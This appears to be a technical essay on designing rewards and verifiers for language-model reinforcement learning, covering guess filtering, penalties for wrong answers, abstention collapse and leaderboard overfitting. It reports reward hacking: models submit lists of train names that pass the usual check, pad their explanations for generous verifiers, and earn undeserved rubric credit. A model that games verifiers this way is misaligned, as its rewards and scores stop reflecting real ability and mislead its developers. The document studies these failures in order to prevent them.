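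For short factual answers, converting multiple-choice questions to free response now looks like the better choice. Chandak and colleagues measured how well different ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B on hard competition problems agreed with the true result, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because it gave the model credit for answers it couldn't produce itself. Using a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to compare free responses with the reference answer scored 0.97.

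### Removing questions that a model can guess

Open questions can have answers that are easy to guess too. *Kimi k1.5* describes a way to filter them out. The developers asked a model to guess each answer without writing any reasoning, and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right. They found that eight guesses were enough to catch most of the easily guessed questions.

A question with guess rate p survives this filter's eight tries with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the filter is more likely to remove questions that are easier to guess.

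| Guess rate | Questions that survive the filter | Chance of a lucky answer in 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 10% | 99% |
| 10% | 43% | 81% |
| 5% | 66% | 56% |
| 1% | 92% | 15% |

With eight tries per question, the filter removes nearly all questions with a 50% guess rate, but only about a third of those with a 5% rate. Each remaining question with a 5% rate would still produce a lucky reward in more than half of all groups of 16 rollouts. With 64 tries, fewer than 4% of the questions with a 5% rate would remain, but the filter would also remove 47% of the questions with an acceptable rate of 1%.

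A model may also answer correctly without reasoning because it knows the answer, as when it remembers a chemical formula. Removing such questions does little harm when training reasoning, but would be a mistake when testing knowledge.

The filter misses guesses that depend on preliminary work. A model that can't guess a FrontierMath answer immediately may still reach it by guessing a single step, as o3-mini-high did. The model being trained may also get better at guessing, so a designer should rerun the filter with later versions of it.

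### Turning a yes/no question into a construction

Yes/no questions are the easiest to guess, but a designer can sometimes replace one with a request for an example. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a suitable problem from KöMaL, a Hungarian competition for high-school students. A grasshopper jumps between positive whole numbers and visits each exactly once. Can the lengths of its jumps also include every positive whole number exactly once?

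The answer is yes, so a random guess would earn reward half the time, and eight guesses would almost always include the right answer. A model with a strong wrong belief could do worse than chance, and the post reports that o3-mini-high consistently gave the wrong answer. The answer doesn't show in either case whether the model understands how to build such a path.

The designer could ask for the path itself. It is infinite, so the verifier can check only part of it. The first ten stops would be too easy, because the list 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on never repeats a number or a jump length. The difficulty is in returning for all the small numbers and lengths that this list leaves out. A better version of the task therefore asks for a list of at most 1,000 positive whole numbers that meets four conditions:

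- No number appears twice.
- Every number from 1 to 100 appears.
- No two jumps between neighboring numbers have the same length.
- Every length from 1 to 100 appears.

If the task used 4 instead of 100, the list 1, 2, 4, 7, 3 would pass because it contains every number from 1 to 4 and its jumps have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. A short program can check the version with 100, and a list of random numbers has practically no chance of passing.

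A systematic solution uses long jumps. If the grasshopper is at x and still has to visit a small number v, it can jump to a distant number y and then back to v. The two jumps have different lengths because x and v differ, and if y is large enough, neither length has occurred before. To use a missing length d, the grasshopper can jump to a distant y and then to y + d. Repeating these moves produces a list that passes, with at most two new entries for each missing number or length. The same method proves the original statement, because the grasshopper can continue forever without leaving out any number or length.

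### What the new version loses

A policy can still pass this test without finding the proof, by writing a program that always jumps to the smallest unvisited number it can reach with an unused length. The program's list begins 1, 2, 4, 7, 3, 8, 14, 5 and meets all four conditions well within 1,000 entries. Replacing 100 with 10,000, and allowing a longer list, would hardly make this harder. The redesign has made blind guessing useless, but a policy can still succeed by search. That matters if the designer wanted an explanation of why the method works, and not just a working method.

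Asking for a construction also works only when the answer is yes. If no such path existed, the model would have nothing to submit, and a finite search couldn't prove that none exists. Training only on such tasks might therefore teach a model to assume that whatever it is asked to find exists. Epoch AI's Open Problems have the same limitation. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of them can't be solved in the required form, in some cases because the object doesn't exist.

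Requiring a checkable object also excludes much of mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges that its collection favors combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially good at this kind of problem. Competition problems with numerical answers have a similar bias. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by someone who has helped select such problems, reports that it was surprisingly hard to write ones that require as much creativity as a proof.

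Outside mathematics, removing the options from multiple-choice questions can exclude a large part of a subject. When Raman and colleagues kept only the MMLU-Pro questions that seemed to make sense without their options, 7,130 of 12,032 remained. Some of these still had answers that a program couldn't score. One was about whether a state court should apply federal or state law, and each option included a reason. Scoring only the choice between federal and state law would let a model guess correctly half the time.

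Designers can keep yes/no questions in mathematics if they require a formal proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems that an AI system must prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Answering "true" or "false" without a proof earns nothing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems with a budget of $300 for each. However, Epoch AI decided against Lean for Open Problems because some of the problems are hard to express in Lean, and because a system might solve a problem but fail to formalize the solution. It also worried that AI systems might exploit obscure bugs in Lean.

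## Can scoring rules make guessing unprofitable?

A designer who can't make an answer hard to guess can change the score for a wrong answer. The usual rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0, so even a guess that is very unlikely to be right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

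Giving −1 for a wrong answer doesn't discourage guessing if abstaining also scores −1. A guess that is right with probability p then scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is 2p more than abstaining. The penalty also makes no difference if the policy can't abstain. Every attempt is then either right or wrong, and because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, +1 and −1 produce exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0.

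*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions that the model answers using retrieved documents. Before training, the model abstained on 7.7% of the test questions. After training with a reward of −1 for both errors and abstentions, it abstained on 0.2%.

### Two standard penalties

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. An answer with a probability p of being right is then worth

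p − (1 − p)L.

A blind guess among k options has p = 1/k. Its expected score is zero if the penalty L is 1/(k − 1), which is 1/3 for four options and 1/9 for ten. On the 100-question exam, the policy that solved 40 questions and guessed on the other 60 averaged 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones. With a penalty of 1/3, it averages 55 − 45/3 = 40, the same as if it had left the 60 questions blank.

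A designer may instead want an answer only when the policy's confidence exceeds some threshold t. Answering must then be worth zero at p = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3, and 0.9 needs 9. Setting the threshold t to 1/k gives the exam correction's penalty of 1/(k − 1) again, so that correction only requires a policy to do better than chance.

Neither penalty depends on how the policy reached its answer, so they can make unreliable guesses unprofitable but not reliable ones. At a threshold of 0.75, a policy that recalls formulas without deriving them and is right 80% of the time still gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per question by answering.

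### Lessons from exams for people

Examiners call the first penalty "formula scoring" or "correction for guessing". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that several Indian entrance exams and the American AMC mathematics contests penalize or have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the SAT. Robert Frary's teaching module *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* explains that candidates should guess when unsure, but skip a question if they would be guessing blindly among all the options.

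One known objection is that guessing can still pay off for candidates with partial knowledge. A candidate who can rule out two of four options has an even chance with the other two, so a guess is worth 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 of a mark on average. *Penalties in multiple-choice and true-false questions* treats this as part marks for knowing something. It also shows that changing the penalty affects only how a blank compares with the other outcomes, not how informed guessers compare with random ones.

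Another objection is that penalties put cautious candidates at a disadvantage. A nervous candidate who leaves that question blank gives up a third of a mark that a bolder candidate with the same knowledge gets. According to the Paris School of Economics' summary of *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, penalties do lead to more blanks, but exams with and without them measure ability about equally well. In simulations, both kinds of exam needed about 30% more questions to match the accuracy of an efficient scoring rule. A University of Antwerp teaching guide recommends no system because 50 years of research haven't settled the matter.

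Partial knowledge is an even bigger problem with models. The small model that Chandak and colleagues trained to pick MMLU-Pro options without seeing the question was right 41% of the time. With ten options, the standard penalty for a wrong answer is 1/9, so this model would still gain 0.41 − 0.59/9 = 0.34 per question. The penalty would have to be about 0.7 to cancel that gain. A designer should set the penalty from a measured guess rate or a chosen threshold, not from the number of options.

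Models aren't risk-averse in the way people are, because training raises their average reward and they have nothing personal at stake in one exam. Without training to be cautious, most models are also too confident. Training can still make a model abstain far too often, but for reasons other than risk aversion.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep making confident false statements partly because benchmarks reward guessing. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its instructions may lead the AI judge to rank an admission of ignorance below a passable answer with factual errors. Developers choose between models using such scores, so a model that admits uncertainty loses to an otherwise identical one that guesses.

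The 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence target to the instructions of existing benchmarks. For example, a question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and state the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. (The paper gives the penalty for a wrong answer at this target as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the target lets a single model do best on both strict and lenient exams by adjusting how often it abstains. If the target is hidden, a model that suits a strict exam will do badly on a lenient one.

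A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no scoring rule stated, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. The company's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini therefore scores higher on plain accuracy, despite making almost four times as many errors.

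When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question. Its accuracy rose 5.8 points to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose 55.9 points to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so most of its original abstentions had avoided wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows the average score per question.

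| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with the check | Penalty of 1, rule stated | Same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check looks harmful when only accuracy counts and helpful when each error loses a point. Telling the models about the penalty also helped by itself. Under the same penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when told about it and 0.05 when not, and Grok 4 scored 0.22 when told and 0.02 when not. But the models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

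The main weakness of the proposal, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that abstains only when told of a penalty may still guess in ordinary use.

### Rewarding abstention during training

Developers can build the same rule into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces the three-way reward for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions back to work by Godin and colleagues in 2019. Wei and colleagues used +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. In *KARL* (2026), Gao, Huang and colleagues compared that reward with one that rewards only right answers, and with their own method, on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of search-engine questions.

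| Model and test | Training reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | None (before training) | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| | Right answers only | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| | Three-way | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ | None (before training) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| | Right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| | Three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
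| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | None (before training) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| | Right answers only | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| | Three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

The three-way reward reduced errors sharply in every case. On CRAG, accuracy was less than 4 points lower than when only right answers were rewarded. On NQ, it was more than 20 points lower, and Qwen gave about half as many right answers as it had before training.

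Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG. Increasing it from 0 to 0.5 raises the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. Abstentions rose by 9.7 percentage points, while right answers fell by 6.1 and wrong ones by 3.6. So about 63% of the answers the model gave up had been right, which is between the two thresholds, as the rule predicts. They conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but they judged the results by right answers minus wrong ones, which also scores abstention as 0.

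*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and rewards an expression of uncertainty as much as a right answer. A model could then earn full reward by never answering, but the trained Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA. According to the paper, keeping the answers it is confident of lets a model earn more reward with the least change to its behavior.

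Other methods adapt the reward to each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, estimates the model's chance p of answering a question correctly and sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − p, with an adjustment if the agent abstains too much or too little. Before the adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward when p exceeds 1 − p, so the threshold is still 50%. But the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining is 2p − 1, twice as large as with a fixed abstention reward of 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts to question difficulty, so the designer doesn't have to specify a level of risk.

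### When a model abstains too often

Gao and colleagues describe an "abstention trap" early in training. Many groups of responses to hard questions contain only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always has a positive advantage. The model soon abstains more on other questions too. In their runs with the smallest batches, the model eventually abstained on every question. Every response then earned the same reward, so the model stopped learning.

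KARL avoids this by checking whether any response in a group is right. If one is, the method gives −1 for both errors and abstentions. If none is, it gives +1 for abstaining. The first stage of training uses a plain reward for right answers on half the questions. When that stage used the plain reward on all the questions, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

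This method has a weakness on questions that are easy to guess. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question almost always include a right answer, so KARL would treat the question as one the model can solve and penalize the model for abstaining. KARL's advantage also depends on the measure. On NQ, Qwen's right answers minus its wrong ones come to 2.1 points with KARL and 6.8 with the three-way reward. Gao and colleagues use a different reliability score, which heavily penalizes a model that rarely answers.

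In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse and isolated its cause. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

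With the reward signal removed from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. Penalties on hard questions had evidently made the model less likely to answer questions in general, including easy ones. The average reward rose toward zero during the collapse, so a developer who watched only the average reward would have seen steady improvement.

Recovery is slow because a model that almost never answers almost never earns reward for answering. Developers often add a KL penalty, a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull also weakens as answers become rare. If P is the probability of answering, the effects of the reward and the penalty are both proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.001 when P is 0.001. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed by step 10 and recovered only after more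 than 6,000 steps. All these runs used short factual questions and models from one family, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing in its first word, so refusals in ordinary prose might behave differently.

### How training can cancel the penalty

GRPO can also undo the designer's choice of penalty. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that grows with the penalty.

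Che and colleagues show that the effective penalty is therefore 1 whenever answers are this rare, which moves the threshold for answering to 50%. With a penalty of 3, a model that is right 60% of the time should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. But the average advantage of its rare answers is 0.6 × 3.87 − 0.4 × 3.87 = +0.77, so training encourages them. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem, but it doesn't prevent the collapse, which occurred in runs that skipped the division.

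One remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence c. The reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a form of the Brier score, and the model maximizes it on average by reporting its confidence honestly. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.79 if it reports 0.7, and 0.70 if it reports certainty. After training, the developer chooses a confidence threshold and withholds answers below it.

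The confidence score alone can favor a less accurate model. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy averages 0.91 if it is right 10% of the time, but only 0.76 if it is right 40% of the time. The researchers therefore added 2 points for each right answer, which raises these averages to 1.11 and 1.56. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model had 94% accuracy and was confident enough to answer 98% of the test questions. Its confidence came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, so the result may not hold for confidence stated in words. The method helps a developer withhold guesses from users, but lucky guesses still earn the 2 points during training.

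### Repeated submissions

These penalties are calculated for one submission per question. Suppose a policy may keep answering a four-option question until it is right, and loses 1/3 of a point for each wrong attempt. Guessing blindly without repeating an option takes 1.5 wrong attempts on average, so it earns 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5. The penalty has to double to 2/3 to bring the average score down to zero. If the scorer keeps only the best attempt, no penalty works, because the policy can always reach the right option.

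Repetition also inflates scores on longer tests. A policy with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly will usually score between 45 and 55 on a 100-question test. If it takes the test ten times and keeps the best score, that score will average about 58, even though the policy's ability hasn't changed. An agent that reruns a noisy speed test and reports its fastest time benefits in the same way.

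Feedback makes this worse. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and a policy submits 100 random answer sheets and sees the score of each. Every score will be close to 50%, with some slightly above and some slightly below. If the policy reverses every sheet that scored below half and then takes a majority vote on each question, the combined sheet will score about 60%, even though the policy would still score 50% on new questions.

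Machine learning competitions have the same problem when entrants can resubmit to a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a mechanism that limits what each submission reveals. The scorer reports a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the best reported score by more than a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the 100 random sheets would produce at most a few new scores. The policy could no longer tell which of the other sheets scored above half, so it would have little to combine.

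Blum and Hardt proved guarantees for the Ladder and tested it against attacks and on real submissions from Kaggle, a platform for such competitions. The Ladder doesn't report genuine improvements smaller than the margin. Entrants can also open several accounts, which increases the number of test questions needed. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that this number grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts and ε is the error the organizer will accept. Ten accounts require about ten times as many questions as one, and halving the error requires about eight times as many. The Ladder protects a score averaged over many questions but not the score on a single question, where going from wrong to right is always a large improvement.

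A limit on attempts is simpler, but Blum and Hardt call such limits a poorly understood heuristic. The best of five attempts at the 100-question test would still average about 56 instead of 50. The scorer can remove that advantage by having the policy choose one final entry, then evaluating that entry once on new questions, or with new runs if the noise comes from the test itself. The lucky entry would then average about 50. This works only if the policy can't see the result and try again. Otherwise, it could keep submitting entries until one scored well on the new questions by luck.

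## Can a checker tell a solved task from a lucky answer?

A penalty for wrong answers lowers the expected reward for guessing, but it can't show whether a particular right answer was a guess. A verifier has to examine more than the answer to determine that. It can test the answer on a restated version of the problem, grade the reasoning, or require a proof that a computer can check.

### Restating the problem

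Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested restatement on puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and says which trains go east and which go west. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the usual verifier runs the model's rule on the trains in the puzzle and checks the directions, rather than comparing the rule with a reference.

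A plain list of trains also passes that check. GPT-5-mini answered one puzzle by listing trains 0 through 9 as eastbound. GPT-5 wrote a similar list as a rule that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, which it identified by name. Neither answer applies to trains outside the puzzle.

To expose such lists, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car but leave colors and other properties unchanged. The verifier runs the model's original answer on the renamed puzzle. A rule like "has a red car" still works, but a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. The model answers only once, and the test doesn't need access to its reasoning.

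The table shows results for some of the models on the 250 hardest of 1,000 puzzles. The last column adds the first two.

| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only the usual check | Score from the usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
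| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5-nano would rank far above GPT-5 on these puzzles under the usual check, although it found a real rule for only 3% of them. More reasoning effort made GPT-5-mini better at finding rules but also more likely to submit lists.

Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to RLVR. None of the eight models they class as trained without RLVR produced any. But of the three OLMo models trained with it, only OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training, produced them. For OpenAI's models, the training method is an assumption.

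Helff and colleagues got better evidence of a cause by training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, changing only the verifier. With the usual verifier, the reward kept rising after about step 250, but the reward on renamed puzzles leveled off. By step 500, the gap between the two rewards was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. When the verifier used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

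Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could instead list each eastbound train's combination of colors and lengths, and that list would still pass after renaming. Running the rule on new trains would expose the list.

For problems with a single answer, the designer can change the numbers or reshuffle the options and have the model answer again. If the attempts are independent, a random guesser gets three versions of a four-option question right 1.6% of the time. A model that solves each version 90% of the time gets all three right only 73% of the time, so the test also fails some models that can usually solve the problem. The test can't detect a model that recalls a correct formula without being able to derive it, because the formula works in every version.

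### Using step scores only to choose examples

Grading the reasoning can catch faults that restatement misses. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is counterfeit, and the model has to find the smallest number of weighings that will identify it. The model weighed the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which could not balance even if all four were genuine. Its conclusions from that weighing were invalid, but its answer, two, was correct.

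Adding step scores to the reward can lead to padding, which remedies such as Clip and Delta are meant to prevent. Ye and colleagues keep the scores out of the reward. Their method, the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), generates extra solutions and uses the scores to choose which to train on. It might generate 16 solutions and keep eight, four right and four wrong if possible. Among the right ones, it keeps those with the highest average step score. The reward still depends only on the final answer, so a wrong solution can't earn credit for steps that look good.

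The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using the version of PROF that filters only the correct solutions.

| Model | Final answer only | Step scores added to the reward | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

Every model did worse with the scores added to the reward than when trained on answers alone, and Ye and colleagues observed long, repetitive solutions. PROF avoided this, but its gains were modest.

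The filter is fairly weak. Claude judged 26% of the correct solutions from the untrained 7B model to be flawed, and discarding the lower-scoring half removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that discarding half at random would have removed. About 18% of the remaining solutions were therefore flawed.

PROF also can't remove a lone lucky answer. If only one of the 16 solutions is right, PROF keeps it regardless of its step scores, because it needs right answers to compare with wrong ones. Yet a lone right answer on a hard problem is especially likely to be lucky.

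Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct answers from the model trained only on final answers and in 6% of those from the PROF model. If these figures are comparable with the 26% from before training, most of the drop came from ordinary training. However, Ding and colleagues saw no such drop when they trained the same base model.

### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended medical and scientific questions. One of two AI graders decided which rubric criteria each response met. They compared the graders with a panel of three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

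Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. They then calculated the share of these that all three panel models rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with the weak grader increasingly earned reward for criteria it hadn't met. This also affected its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept most of its improvement to the end.

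The wrongly credited criteria fall into three groups of similar size. In the first, the criterion has several parts and the response meets only some of them, such as recommending rest when the criterion asks for rest and fluids. In the second, the grader credits a claim that the response only implies. In the third, the response mentions the right topic but not the specific point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

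The 15% to 28% that remained with the strong grader may not come from learned exploitation. A grader with a constant error rate will give some undeserved credit, and some of the apparent errors may be the panel's. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel models did.

A better grader also can't correct a faulty rubric. After a policy's medical training with the strong grader, three judge models using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained policy's on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

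Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics are partly the cause, because about 90% of their weight goes to including something and only 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. They didn't test this by training with a different balance. The strong grader still helped, since overall quality dropped less than half as much as with the weak one.

### When a program knows the right reasons

These studies rely on AI models to decide which reasoning is sound. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can calculate this exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. A model receives the rules and a decision and must explain the decision in a few sentences.

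The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all. It finds every minimal set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are. The exact reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites:

reward = 2PR / (P + R).

An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it earns 0.55. Overlong explanations and wrong decisions incur small deductions.

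Arunkumar and colleagues then weakened this verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version. The exact program also scored every response, but the model received no reward from it. The table gives each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. An error of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The last column gives the exact reward after training, compared with 0.731 at the start. Two values come from two runs.

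| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Exact reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision, "allow" or "block" | 0.45 | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures only recall | 0.19 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.19 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.04 | 0.844, 0.806 |
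| Is missing one of the rules | 0.07 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.09 | 0.865 |

The two verifiers that ignored irrelevant features led the model to pad its explanations, raising citations to between seven and nine per explanation. The explanations didn't get longer, so monitoring length would have missed the problem. Checking only the decision gave the model almost nothing to learn from, because all the responses in a group earned the same reward on 137 of 150 steps. Random misreading weakened the training signal. The other three verifiers did little or no harm because they usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

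Arunkumar and colleagues claim that a designer can predict how training will fail before it starts. The designer prepares explanations of known quality, measures the verifier's selection error, and checks whether it scores the explanations too generously or too strictly on average. A short trial run shows how often all the responses in a group earn the same reward. Training against a generous verifier with a substantial selection error tends to produce padding, unless the responses in a group usually earn the same reward.

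They also fitted a formula for the loss of exact reward:

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with differing rewards,

where β is 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for strict ones. In one of the padding runs, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, close to the actual loss of 0.20. But they fitted the formula after seeing these results, and its constants failed on a second implementation, where β was only 0.57 for generous verifiers. The verifier that checked whether the cited features settled the decision caused an average loss of 0.22 in the original runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten new ones.

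The kinds of failure did recur, so the audit is useful for spotting a dangerous verifier but not for estimating how much damage it will do. Arunkumar and colleagues advise designers to prefer strict verifiers when they must choose, but in their original runs, misreading 15% of features made scores stricter on average and did about as much damage as padding.

### Is a reasoning grader one more thing to game?

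A grader of reasoning is also a verifier, so a model can learn to exploit its mistakes too. The padding under step scores and the rising errors under the weak rubric grader support this. Even the expert-calibrated panel that Ren and colleagues used missed 39% of confirmed hacks.

But the amount of gaming depends heavily on the grader. Undeserved credit didn't become more common under the strong rubric grader, and the language-model judge in the exact-reward study did no measurable harm. Training can also improve a grader, as it did with FAPO's error-finder.

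Another option is to grade the same answer several times. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a system that accepts a written proof only if an AI grader finds it correct in all eight independent readings. If each reading had a 30% chance of catching a flaw, eight would catch it 94% of the time. But if each reading wrongly rejected 3% of sound proofs, eight would reject 22%. Readings by the same model also tend to miss the same flaws, so the real benefit is smaller. The system still graded proofs better than GPT-5.5 on a separate test set.

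*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a second model to grade the criticisms written by the first grading model. The average quality score of those criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the second model both assigned these scores and supplied part of the training reward, so some of the rise could come from exploiting flaws in the second model's grading.

On balance, a strong grader is worth using, but the evidence comes from favorable conditions. In both the rubric and the exact-reward studies, the graders were more capable than the small policies they graded. A company training the strongest model available has no stronger model to grade it.

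### Why a guess can't pass as a formal proof

A formal proof removes the need for a judge. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A model that found the solutions 2 and 4 to 2ⁿ = n² by trial would also have to prove that no other positive whole number works. It can guess freely while looking for a proof, because only a valid proof counts.

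The designer has to restrict what the model may write as its answer. Suppose the task is to find all positive whole numbers n with 2ⁿ = n² by completing and proving the statement "the solutions are exactly the members of the set ___". A model could fill the blank with "all positive whole numbers n with 2ⁿ = n²", which makes the statement true by definition without solving the equation. Requiring an explicit list of numbers prevents this.

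### When the theorem says the wrong thing

The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem matches the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems from five sets and their variants. The checks found 398 defects that a program could confirm, such as false theorems and contradictory assumptions. Some are duplicates, because the variants share problems.

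Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A theorem stating that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers is false in Lean, because (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3, not 2. Such mistakes can make a problem impossible to prove. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems, one model solved three and another solved two.

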